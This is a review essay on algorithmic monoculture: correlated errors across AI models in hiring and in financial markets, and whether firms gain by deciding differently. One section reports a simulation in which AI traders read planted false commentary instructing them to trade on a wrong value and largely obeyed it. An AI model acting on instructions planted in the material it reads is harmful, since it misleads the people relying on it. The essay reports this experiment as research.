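The result for polyculture depends on the last assumption. A follow-up paper, *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024), proves that the result reverses when errors are "long-tailed", meaning that huge ones are not especially rare. An applicant's best score then mostly reflects one huge error in their favor. As the number of firms grows, all applicants become equally likely to be hired, whatever their true value. If errors follow an exponential distribution, which lies between the two cases, adding firms changes little in the paper's simulations.

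A lone firm with long-tailed errors would do even worse. An interviewer whose judgement is usually good, but who sometimes falls completely for a hopeless candidate, could cause such errors. Because the firm would accept only the few people who impressed it most, it would select for its own biggest mistakes. If it was small compared with the market, its hires would be close to a random draw from the people available to it, nearly all of whom the algorithm had rejected. In the 25-firm market, their average value is about 0.33, half that of its rivals' hires.

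Peng and Garg also tested independent evaluation with real prediction models. In the 2024 version of *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, they used census data on people in Texas and counted people above a certain income as good applicants. They trained 45 simple models, each on a different pair of facts about a person, and kept the 20 most accurate. From these they drew 50 random sets of five models with similar accuracy. For each set, they simulated one market in which five firms each used a different model, and five markets in which all the firms shared one of the models. In 47 of the 50 sets, the firms using different models hired more good applicants than the firms in any of the five shared-model markets.

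With data from California, using different models beat the best shared model in only 19 of 50 sets, although it beat the average shared model in 44. Peng and Garg suggest that the errors in the Californian data may have had longer tails. Variety therefore did not reliably beat the best shared model, which firms would presumably choose. These experiments changed the models used across the whole market and did not test a firm that opted out alone.

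### Differing without giving up the algorithm

A firm may be able to avoid competing with its rivals for the same applicants while still using the shared algorithm. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) modelled firms that all see the same score for each applicant, which is the applicant's chance of passing an interview. Each firm can interview only a limited share of applicants, and people with several offers choose among them at random.

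Suppose two firms can each interview a fifth of the applicants, whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If both interview the top fifth, and an applicant who passes one interview also passes the other, each firm hires 45% of the people it interviews. If one firm switches to the second fifth, it hires 70% of its interviewees. Its rival now has the top fifth to itself and hires 90%, so the rival again gains more than the firm that switched.

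When ten firms all interview the top fifth of candidates, each hires only 9% of its interviewees. If one firm moves a tier down, it hires 70% of its interviewees, while the other nine each hire 10%. The firm that moves still trusts the algorithm completely and has no information of its own. It benefits from avoiding the candidates everyone else wants. The model exaggerates this benefit by treating all successful hires as equally valuable, but employers who can't compete for the top candidates often do look one tier down.

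Baek and colleagues find that when every firm behaves like this, together they hire almost as many people as a central planner could arrange, at least if there are many firms or each can interview few applicants. But a firm can't easily tell where the others are interviewing. In a simplified version with two pools of applicants, it would need hundreds of its own observations to learn which pool would give it more hires. Baek and colleagues conclude that firms are unlikely to work this out unless the hiring platform tells them how many others are interviewing each candidate. If a vendor offered these counts, firms could spread out across candidates without hiring extra human evaluators.

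### How much can firms lose together?

When firms freely choose how to rank candidates, they may leave good people unhired. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) put a limit on this loss. They extend the two-firm model of Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan to any number of firms, each choosing from its own menu of private and shared rankings. The price of anarchy is the highest total value that firms could obtain by coordinating, divided by the lowest total at which no firm would want to change its choice. They prove that this ratio is never more than 2, so once no firm wants to change its choice, the firms together obtain at least half of the value they could have had by coordinating.

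The proof compares the equilibrium with the best possible arrangement. At equilibrium, firms that choose earlier may already have hired some of the people a firm would hire in the best arrangement. If the people taken this way account for at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the equilibrium total is at least half of the best. Otherwise, more than half of that value is in people who are still available when their firm in the best arrangement chooses. Each firm could switch to the ranking it would use in the best arrangement and, on average, do at least as well as hiring those of its people who are still available. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms together must already be getting at least as much as those people are worth, which is more than half of the best total.

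The limit can't be improved much. Suppose only two candidates in a huge pool are any good, and they are almost equally valuable. One ranking always puts the better one first and lists everybody else at random. Another always places both near the top, in random positions. If many firms all use the first ranking, they will almost certainly miss the second good candidate and get about half the value they could have had. Yet no firm gains by switching, because it would give up its chance at the better candidate.

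The theorem assumes that for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to put them in the right order as the wrong one. Systematic bias against a group could violate this. If the wrong order can be up to twice as likely as the right one, the limit rises from 2 to 5, and with no restriction, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that no hire leaves a firm worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that without this assumption, the best total can be positive while the equilibrium total is negative, so the loss can't be expressed as a ratio.

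A limit of 2 still allows very large losses, so it doesn't by itself show that monoculture is harmless. The reasoning behind the limit is more useful to a firm considering opting out. At equilibrium, a firm can't gain by switching to any other ranking already available to it. So a firm can profit by leaving the shared algorithm only if the market hasn't reached equilibrium or the firm has found a new source of information.

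### Would competition already have closed the gap?

Hedden and Raghavan rely on this kind of reasoning when they argue that a stable monoculture must be accurate enough to deny newcomers a significant edge. Their argument is sound if firms can get new information cheaply, that information leads to different mistakes, and newcomers can enter freely, but all three conditions are somewhat doubtful.

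In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, firms pay nothing for either ranking. Hedden and Raghavan point out that collecting data and building models is expensive. They imagine one algorithm that uses a personality test and another that uses applicants' social media. Each source might add little to the other, and combining them might not be worth the cost. If so, a monoculture can persist even though it misses good applicants, because finding them would cost a firm more than they are worth to it.

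The models differ on how often this would happen. Suppose an average hire is worth $50,000 to a firm. The 2.2% gain in the three-candidate example is then worth about $1,100. In the pymetrics data, each position received 2,404 applications on average, and Bommasani and colleagues note that people could not feasibly have reviewed them all. A firm making one hire from that many applications would use up the gain by spending 50 cents on each. In the 25-firm market, the gain is about 20%, or nearly $10,000 per hire, and each opening has only 50 applicants, so a firm could spend almost $200 evaluating each one. Human evaluation could therefore be worth its cost where good candidates are valuable and applicants are few. For a popular entry-level job, a firm could probably afford a second opinion only from another AI system.

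The second assumption is that the newcomer's errors are independent of the algorithm's. If its ranking copied the algorithm's half the time and was independent otherwise, its gain in the three-candidate example would fall from 2.2% to 1.1%. Hedden and Raghavan expect algorithms to share errors, much as people do, because the algorithms learn from overlapping data. They argue that this makes polyculture less valuable than its supporters think, but shared errors also weaken their own inference from stability. A monoculture might last because every affordable alternative makes much the same mistakes, rather than because it makes few.

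There is some evidence that employers used to differ more. Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. The share of applicants whom every company rejected was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce, which was not true of the pymetrics data. A firm that went back to its own methods might therefore make quite different choices from its rivals. But independent rejections could come from careless screening as easily as from each company's own insight, so we learn little from this about whether those choices would be good.

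New firms may lack the data to enter freely. To build a model for a job, pymetrics used game results from at least 50 people already doing that job for the employer, and a new company doesn't have 50 such employees. This matters less for large firms, which have the data and could leave the shared algorithm themselves. But if a firm succeeds by using a new source of information, a vendor could add that source to the shared algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan find in simulations that combining many evaluations into one algorithm works better than leaving them separate. A firm that expects a vendor to add its new source may decide not to look for one.

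The most serious problem with the argument may be that competition can close the gap only if somebody notices it, and employers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have performed. Hedden and Raghavan, who raise this problem separately, simulated a simple version in which 1,000 people in turn chose between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. If the better option had bad luck early on, people stopped trying it and never learned that it was better. This happened more often when everybody saw the same records than when separate groups kept their own. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture.

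The same failure could hide an opportunity from competitors. If every firm rejects self-taught programmers, for example, no firm has data on how well they perform, and a newcomer would have to risk hiring some to find out. A monoculture could therefore last for years while a large advantage was available to any firm that tried. But if firms do experiment, the longer the monoculture lasts, the less likely it is that such an advantage exists.

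## Do firms that use AI make the same mistakes?

In the hiring models above, every rival uses the same algorithm and so makes the same mistakes. Real firms buy from different vendors, adapt what they buy, and often leave the final decision to a person. They will make the same mistakes only if many of them use the same AI model or different models make similar errors, and if each firm's adaptations and human decisions don't remove the similarity. Most of the evidence is about the AI models' errors, and much less is about how firms use the models.

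### How many firms use the same model?

Most of the figures on concentration are about hiring software. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 figure of 700 companies using HireVue, including over 30% of the Fortune 100. The May 2023 figure of over 60%, mentioned earlier, comes from an article about HireVue buying another vendor, Modern Hire, so the merger may explain part of the rise.

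These numbers are too old to describe the market in 2026. They also count a vendor's customers, but a competitor needs to know how many of its rivals' decisions go through one model. Bone and colleagues cite more recent surveys in which 62% of British companies said they use AI for hiring but did not say which AI. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, describes businesses as spreading their work across hundreds of models from dozens of providers. If that is typical, few markets are close to a literal monoculture.

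Even firms with the same vendor may not share a model. Among the 156 employers in the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues found that only 142 of the 12,090 possible pairs, or about 1%, had a model in common. So the argument from correlated errors depends heavily on whether different models make the same mistakes.

### Do different models err alike?

They do, much more often than chance would produce. Kim and colleagues found, in the test described earlier, that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Their second test used 349 models from a public leaderboard and 12,032 questions, most with ten possible answers. When two of those models were both wrong, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

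In their third test, which was closer to what firms do, twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated a quarter of the combinations themselves. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the gaps between each model's ratings and the researchers' had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means the gaps were unrelated and 1 means they moved together perfectly. These gaps may not all have been errors, since people also disagree about résumés.

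On the larger leaderboard, when two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company (by about 7 percentage points) or had the same underlying architecture (by about 8). More accurate models also agreed more. In the 71-model test, two models from different companies that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would be expected to give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions both missed. For one pair, from Google and a company called Writer, the figure was 99.9%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A firm that changes vendor to be different may therefore get much the same model.

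Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the link with accuracy more closely. Their measure compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as fairly similar.

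Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained further to follow instructions. This fits Bone and colleagues' finding that such training made ten models' hiring choices more alike.

These models are now old, but newer ones behave similarly. Chen tested 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between models from different providers, errors had a correlation of 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Between models from the same provider, the figures were 0.53 and 0.40, so changing provider made little difference. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge which of two answers is better. On one set of answers, leading commercial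 models from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models.

Numerical estimates can be even more alike. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate unfamiliar quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.77 for three models' forecasts of future events.

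### Agreement in error and accuracy when rivals err

A firm profits when its rivals are wrong and it is right. The 60% figure, the best known of these numbers, does not measure how often that happens, because it covers only cases where both models are wrong. Two pairs of models can agree equally often in their errors and still give a competitor very different opportunities. In this example, each model answers 1,000 questions.

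| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Questions each model gets wrong | 200 | 200 |
| Questions both get wrong | 150 | 50 |
| Questions on which both give the same wrong answer | 90 | 30 |
| Agreement when both err | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy when the other model errs | 25% | 75% |

When a firm's rival errs, the firm is right three times as often if the two use the second pair of models, one each, instead of the first. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that does distinguish the pairs, which is how often both models give the same wrong answer in cases where at least one errs. The rate is 36% for the first pair and 9% for the second.

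The problem is worse for accept-or-reject decisions, which are the ones firms most often give to screening software. With only two options, two models that both get a decision wrong must have given the same answer, so agreement in error is 100% for any two models.

An ordinary error correlation is more useful. If two models have the same accuracy *p*, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then each is right on a share

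*p*(1 − *ρ*)

of the cases the other gets wrong. With independent errors, *ρ* is 0 and the share is simply the model's usual accuracy. In the table, the correlation is about 0.69 for the first pair and 0.06 for the second.

Accuracy when rivals err can also be roughly estimated from published results. In Kim and colleagues' 71-model test, a typical pair of models from different companies agreed on 69% of all questions, on 60% of those both got wrong, and on 24% of those at least one got wrong. These figures imply that each model was right on about 71% of questions and that both were wrong on about 16%, so each was right on about 43% of the questions the other got wrong. The next table adds the same estimate for their larger test and applies the formula to the six leading commercial judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*.

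| Test | Typical accuracy | Agreement when both err | Accuracy when the other model errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, four options | 71% | 60% | 43% |
| Kim and colleagues, mostly ten options | 46% | 40% | 25% |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, first set of answer pairs | 89% | 100% | 50% |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, second set of answer pairs | 68% | 100% | 40% |

The models in the first row are more alike than those in the second when judged by agreement in error. But they are also right more often when another model errs, partly because they are more accurate in general. There are only two options in the last two rows, so a coin toss would be right on half of the other model's errors. A second leading model does no better than a coin toss on the first of these sets and worse on the second.

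In all four rows, a model's accuracy on the cases that another model gets wrong is roughly 55% to 60% of its usual accuracy. Results vary more on other tasks. Chen's correlations, which cover models of very different quality, range from 0.25 on graduate-level science questions to 0.53 on mathematics problems.

This reduces the gain from using a different AI model but does not remove it. Suppose that in the earlier contest for a split prize, nine rivals share a model that is right 90% of the time, and the lone firm uses an equally accurate model from another vendor. The lone firm leads each rival by 0.08 if the two models' errors are independent, and by 0.048 if the errors have a correlation of 0.4. The lead shrinks in proportion to the correlation, but a lone firm whose model is at least as accurate as its rivals' stays ahead unless the two models make exactly the same errors.

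A less accurate model can be just as good for this purpose. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a correlation of only 0.07 between the leading commercial judges and open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. At that correlation, an open-weight judge that is right 75% of the time would be right on about 66% of the cases that a commercial judge with 89% accuracy gets wrong. A second commercial judge from another provider would be right on about 52% of them. If nine rivals all used the same commercial model, the firm would earn almost exactly the same with the open-weight judge as with the second commercial one. However, the 0.07 figure comes only from the first set of answers, and such a low correlation may not hold for other tasks.

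### When every model is wrong

If rivals use several different models, a firm wins alone only when all of them err, and correlations between pairs of models don't show how often that happens. For example, suppose three models are each wrong half the time across four equally common kinds of case. All three err on the first kind, and a different one errs alone on each of the other three. Any two models are both wrong a quarter of the time, just as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three are also wrong together a quarter of the time, twice as often as they would be with independent errors.

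Chen found a similar excess in real models. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2%, while a standard statistical model built from the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but Chen also found an excess on a harder set of mathematics problems and on programming tasks.

Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions. When the questions were multiple-choice, at least one model got each question right, but when the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on ten. With a list of options, some model will usually pick the right one, perhaps by luck. Choosing a product design or a strategy is more like writing an answer, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often all of a firm's rivals can be wrong together.

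When one AI model gets a question wrong, another model on the market often gets it right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of the 15 models was wrong on 9.5% of questions, but all 15 were wrong on only 1.6%. At least one other model was therefore right on about 83% of the best model's errors, even though models that erred on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. To benefit, a competitor would need to know which model to believe. A majority vote of all 15 did not solve this problem, since it was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.

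A firm would not always need people in order to decide differently. On most of the best model's errors, it could in principle have got the right answer from another AI system. It would need people, or information that none of the models had, only where every available model fails. Those cases could be valuable to a firm with good human judgement, but they might also be the ones that people find hardest.

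### Shared habits or hard questions?

AI models can make the same mistakes simply because some questions are difficult, just as two students can fail the same exam questions without copying from each other. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this using the data that Kim and colleagues had used. They estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question and answer option, then checked whether models still agreed more than these estimates would predict. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than predicted.

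That finding would seriously weaken the idea of an AI monoculture, but Jo and colleagues also show why it may be misleading. They had to infer each question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong, so questions in a blind spot shared by all the models would look difficult. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed related, because any question they all got wrong counted as difficult. The similarity between OpenAI's models reappeared once the sample included other companies' models. Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, and conclude that the data can't settle which explanation is right.

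If the models share errors because the questions are hard for everybody, a firm that relies on its own people instead will probably get those questions wrong too. But if the errors come from a tendency the models acquired in training, people without that tendency could do well on those cases.

There is some evidence for each explanation. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain why better models are more alike. But *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) compared diagnostic systems with two dermatologists and found that the dermatologists' errors partly predicted where the systems would all fail. A little of the agreement may also come from how the tests are designed. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*,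 compared 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the main thing they shared was a preference for certain answer letters, though this was mainly due to one small model.

Without settling this dispute, a firm can take past cases that the common models got wrong and check how often its own staff or system got them right. That directly measures the firm's accuracy when rivals err, whatever caused the errors.

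### Do real decisions end up the same?

To measure whether decisions coincide, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a simple ratio in 2022. They divide the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share that would be expected if the decisions were independent:

share failed by everyone / (first failure rate × second failure rate × ...)

Suppose three employers reject 50%, 50% and 40% of applicants. If their decisions were independent, 10% of applicants would be rejected by all three. If 20% actually are, outcome homogenization is 2, the actual rate divided by the expected rate. A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce.

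The study of pymetrics, published at the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness in computing, made this comparison with real applicants. They played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a model for each position then recommended them or not. The models recommended 58.2% of applicants on average. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If every position had rejected the average 41.8% independently, the figure would have been about 3%, which makes outcome homogenization roughly 3. (Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate for their baseline, and the excess was highly significant.)

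The finding about people who applied to ten positions is based on much less data. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the 4% who failed at all of them were about 20 people. Most applicants (84%) applied to just one position, so they could not have been rejected repeatedly within this system.

Because pymetrics had kept its models, Bommasani and colleagues could also test what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They had 495 models score 939 applicants, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to positions linked to those they had actually chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The models' rejections therefore overlapped, but far from completely. An employer looking for people this vendor's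 models had rejected would often have found that another of the vendor's clients was willing to consider them.

Part of the gap between the two studies may come from differences in the applicants and not from the algorithms. In the earlier study, of older hiring methods at 108 large companies, rejections were close to independent. But the researchers had invented the applicants and made their résumés about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants vary in quality, and even employers who judged them independently would often reject the same weak ones.

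Overlapping decisions don't prove overlapping mistakes. Bone and colleagues come closer to isolating a mistake, because they varied an applicant's apparent age while keeping skills and job history the same. The fully trained models were 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants than their raw versions were, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten models. All ten models rejected between 12.2% and 21.7% of applicants, depending on the demographic group. If age made no difference to performance in these jobs, an employer that judged older applicants fairly could hire good people whom its rivals undervalued. However, the applicants were imaginary, and the effect on any one decision is small.

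The choice of models also made a large difference in simulated hiring. In one of Kim and colleagues' simulations, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. About 20% got none when each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, and 75% would get none if all the firms used the same model. In another simulation, firms with one job each competed to hire. Their hires were worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model and best when each used one of the newest models, even though the newest models made more similar errors than a random mixture did. In that market, the firms as a group gained more from accuracy than from extra variety.

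Markets can also break up an initial consensus. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market run by AI agents. The agents' choices were extremely concentrated on the first day. Whether the choices stayed concentrated depended on how the market's prices, capacities and ratings responded, not on the mix of models.

### What firms add to the model

A firm can change a model's decisions by writing its own instructions, giving it private data, or having a person review the results. Instructions may change the decisions the least. Kim and colleagues tried a short prompt and a much more detailed one for rating résumés, and the two sets of ratings were strongly correlated. But both prompts asked for the same kind of judgement. A firm that told the model to look for something its rivals ignored might get results that differ more from theirs. Ali's experiments suggest that prompts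 can also have a smaller effect in the other direction. When every question came with the same worked examples, a single model's errors became related across questions. Firms that copy a popular prompt could therefore share some errors caused by the prompt.

Private data seems a more promising way to avoid shared mistakes. In their 2022 experiments, Bommasani and colleagues trained models either on exactly the same records or on separate samples from the same source. Sharing records usually increased the number of people failed by every model, even though accuracy was the same. They also adapted large general-purpose models to new tasks. Adjusting all of a model's parameters produced less overlap in failures than leaving it unchanged and training only a simple final layer. In the image tests, models built from scratch overlapped more than either, perhaps because they all learned the quirks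 of one small dataset. Decisions can therefore be alike even when firms don't start from a common model.

Pymetrics trained each employer's model on data about its own staff, but this private data did not help much when the employer had no new information about the applicant. All the models relied on much the same games, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days. Someone who played badly once could be judged on those scores by every pymetrics client they applied to for most of a year.

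Human review might reduce the overlap the most. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on hiring with fewer applications, in which recruiters shortlisted between 18% and 31% of the candidates whom an algorithm had ranked in the bottom half. If each of four employers shortlisted a quarter of the people its model rejected, and they chose independently, the share of applicants rejected by all four would fall from 10% to about 3%, roughly the level that chance would produce. If recruiters all chose the same sort of person, the share would fall much less. And with over 2,000 applications for each position, recruiters would never see many of the rejected applicants.

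None of these studies followed the same cases through competing firms' final decisions to the results. The pymetrics data covers real applicants and many employers, but doesn't show whom they hired or how well those people did the job. The simulations include measures of quality, but don't include real firms, which have their own instructions, records and reviewers. It is well established that different AI models share many errors, but no one has measured how many of those errors remain in competing firms' decisions.

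## What do financial regulators fear from shared AI, and what do the experiments show?

Shared mistakes can do more damage in financial markets than in hiring, because each firm's trades change the prices other firms face. An employer that wrongly rejects a good applicant mostly harms that applicant and itself. If many funds wrongly sell the same share, its price falls, which can make other funds sell too.

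Regulators fear that many firms using the same AI models or data will reach similar conclusions and build up similar positions. After a shock, such as bad news or a jump in volatility, they would all try to sell at once. With few buyers, prices would fall further than the news justifies. The fall would trigger more selling, because many funds follow rules that make them cut their holdings after a loss.

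*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) gives a simple formula for the last step. If every 1% fall triggers enough selling to push the price down by another *κ*%, an initial fall grows to 1/(1 − *κ*) times its size. Suppose bad news takes 4% off the real value of a share, and *κ* is 0.5. The price falls by 4%, then 2%, then 1% and so on, for a total of 8%. A share that cost 100 now costs 92 but is worth 96, so anyone who buys at the bottom gains about 4.3% when the price recovers. If *κ* is only 0.2, the price stops at 95 and the gain is about 1%.

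Regulators care about the whole fall in prices, but a firm that decides differently can profit only from the part that later reverses, and only if it has cash to buy while the others are selling.

### How much of this rests on data?

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in 2024 that widespread use of AI could make firms' methods more alike and markets more correlated, according to *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025). An updated version of the paper (Hansen and Lee, 2026) attributes a related concern, about market concentration, to the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee in 2025. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) finds much the same worries in reports from the Bank for International Settlements and the OECD.

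In November 2026, the European Central Bank published a special feature by Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*. According to a summary by EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, and relying on the same technology could expose them to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks.

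Most of the data behind these warnings concern the start of the sequence. About 20% of companies in the European Union used some form of AI in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points in a year, and American surveys show more use in finance than in manufacturing. Use is also concentrated among a few providers. According to figures Kohli cites, one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot usage in September 2026, and three received 88% of what businesses spent on access to models.

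Nobody has comparable data on whether firms that use the same provider hold the same shares, or would sell them on the same day. The central bank's feature calls for better data on how firms use AI. In a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors, also cited by Kohli, 62% used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions. The evidence for the later steps of the sequence therefore comes from reasoning, simulations and past crashes in which funds shared some other method.

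Regulators worry about operational failures as well as shared misjudgement. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) treats heavy reliance on a few outside providers as an operational risk. If a provider's service fails, its customers may be unable to trade or approve loans. A competitor with a different system could then take their business, even if that system makes the same judgements when both are working. A firm could therefore gain this advantage by keeping a backup, without deciding differently.

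### Do AI traders lean the same way?

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether different models trade alike. They gave seven language models 64 imaginary situations that differed in the recent trend, volatility, analysts' views, and the gap between an asset's price and its real value. They presented each situation to each model five times and averaged the five responses.

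Some similarity is harmless, because any sensible trader buys an underpriced asset, and this pushes the price towards its real value. So Ross and colleagues estimated how strongly each model reacted to the gap between price and real value, removed that part of its trading, and compared the rest for all 21 pairs of models.

The leftover trading was correlated between models, and more strongly between more capable ones. Capability was measured by general tests, not by skill at trading. Having the same provider made no clear difference. Together, capability and provider explained 48% or 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs of models, depending on the capability test used.

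If *σ*² is the variance of one trader's leftover trading, *ρ* the average correlation between two traders, and *N* the number of traders, the variance of their average is

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, because their separate errors cancel out. The second doesn't contain *N*, so it is a floor that adding traders can't lower. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which give the values in this table.

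| Number of traders | Variance of their average | If they were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| No limit | 0.0100 | 0 |

The floor is a problem for a firm that tries to be different by picking another of these models. If all pairs are about equally correlated, each model's leftover trading is the crowd's common lean plus some noise of its own. When the crowd leans towards selling, the firm's model will on average lean just as far the same way. A less capable model would probably lean less, but it would also be less accurate.

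The study is small, and each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could change the result. Averaging five responses also removes some randomness, which makes the models look more alike than they would in single decisions. Leftover trading isn't necessarily mistaken, since an analyst's view may be worth following. The floor shows that the crowd shares a lean that doesn't cancel out, but trading against it is profitable only if the crowd is wrong.

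### What if every trader reads the same false commentary?

Ross and colleagues next put AI traders into a simulated market for one asset, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's real value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later dropped to 90. They used copies of a single model in each run and ran each setting five times. The more random traders they replaced with AI, the closer the price stayed to the real value. With only AI traders, the average gap was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but traded the most cautiously.

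In a market like this, betting against the crowd loses money because the crowd is right. A trader who agreed with the crowd but acted faster might earn part of a gap of 1% or 2%, less the market maker's 0.5% spread between buying and selling prices.

The result reversed when every trader received the same false commentary. In each round, they read eight comments claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and telling them to trade on a lower estimate. With only AI traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times what it was with only random traders. Haiku traded in the right direction 54% of the time, Gemini 68% and Sonnet 42%, whereas all three did so 100% of the time with neutral commentary.

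This experiment used only three runs per setting, and it partly measured obedience because the comments included instructions. The random traders did better because they didn't read anything. The experiment also had no comparison with human traders, who might have been fooled by eight unanimous comments too.

If the price fell to the level that the comments implied, a firm that ignored them could buy the asset and gain 25–30% once the price returned to its real value. But the comments continued throughout the simulation, so there was no reason for the price to recover, and the firm would have had to hold the asset while everyone else kept selling. The same models traded correctly when they read neutral comments, so a firm could have avoided the mistake without changing models, by giving the shared model different information.

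### Do AI traders herd?

Hansen and Lee's result was more reassuring because they studied a narrower kind of herding, in which traders ignore their own information to follow others. They repeated an experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals in London. Participants trade an asset that will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. They see the price and the earlier trades, and each gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Before seeing it, they say what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. Someone who would buy in both cases is ignoring the signal, and is herding if most earlier traders bought.

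In one version of the experiment, the price fully reflects the earlier trades, and following the private signal is always best. In the other, the price reacts too slowly, so after several purchases it can be best to buy regardless of the private signal.

| | Professionals | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Price reacts fully: followed their own signal | 46% | 61% |
| Price reacts fully: traded the same way whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
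| Price reacts slowly: followed their own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Price reacts slowly: traded the same way whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

The remaining decisions were mostly choices not to trade after one or both signals. The AI figures are averages for four models that are now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. When these agents ignored their signal, they always traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI could lead to fewer price bubbles, but caution that future models may behave differently.

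### How can AI agents herd less and still make the same mistakes?

Suppose ten traders each get their own report on a company. Each report is right 70% of the time, and its errors are independent of the others'. If all the traders follow their own reports, nobody herds, and the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. If all ten get the same report instead, they are all wrong together 30% of the time. By Hansen and Lee's definition there is still no herding, because each trader follows their own information without looking at the other traders.

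The experiment with private signals resembles the first case, and the false commentary resembles the second. In a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Liu asks what would count as private information for a real AI agent, since almost everything it can read is public. If firms give their agents only public news, low herding won't do much to make their trades differ. Liu also notes that the human results date from before 2009, so today's professionals might behave differently.

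In Hansen and Lee's experiment, the agents avoided herding partly because they shared the mistake of ignoring earlier trades. In one round, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. Given those trades, the asset was worth 83 on average, even after a bad signal. Claude 3.7 considered only its bad signal, valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell, which would have lost 21 on average, while buying would have gained 21. Both Claude models calculated the asset's value from the signal alone in over 99% of their explanations.

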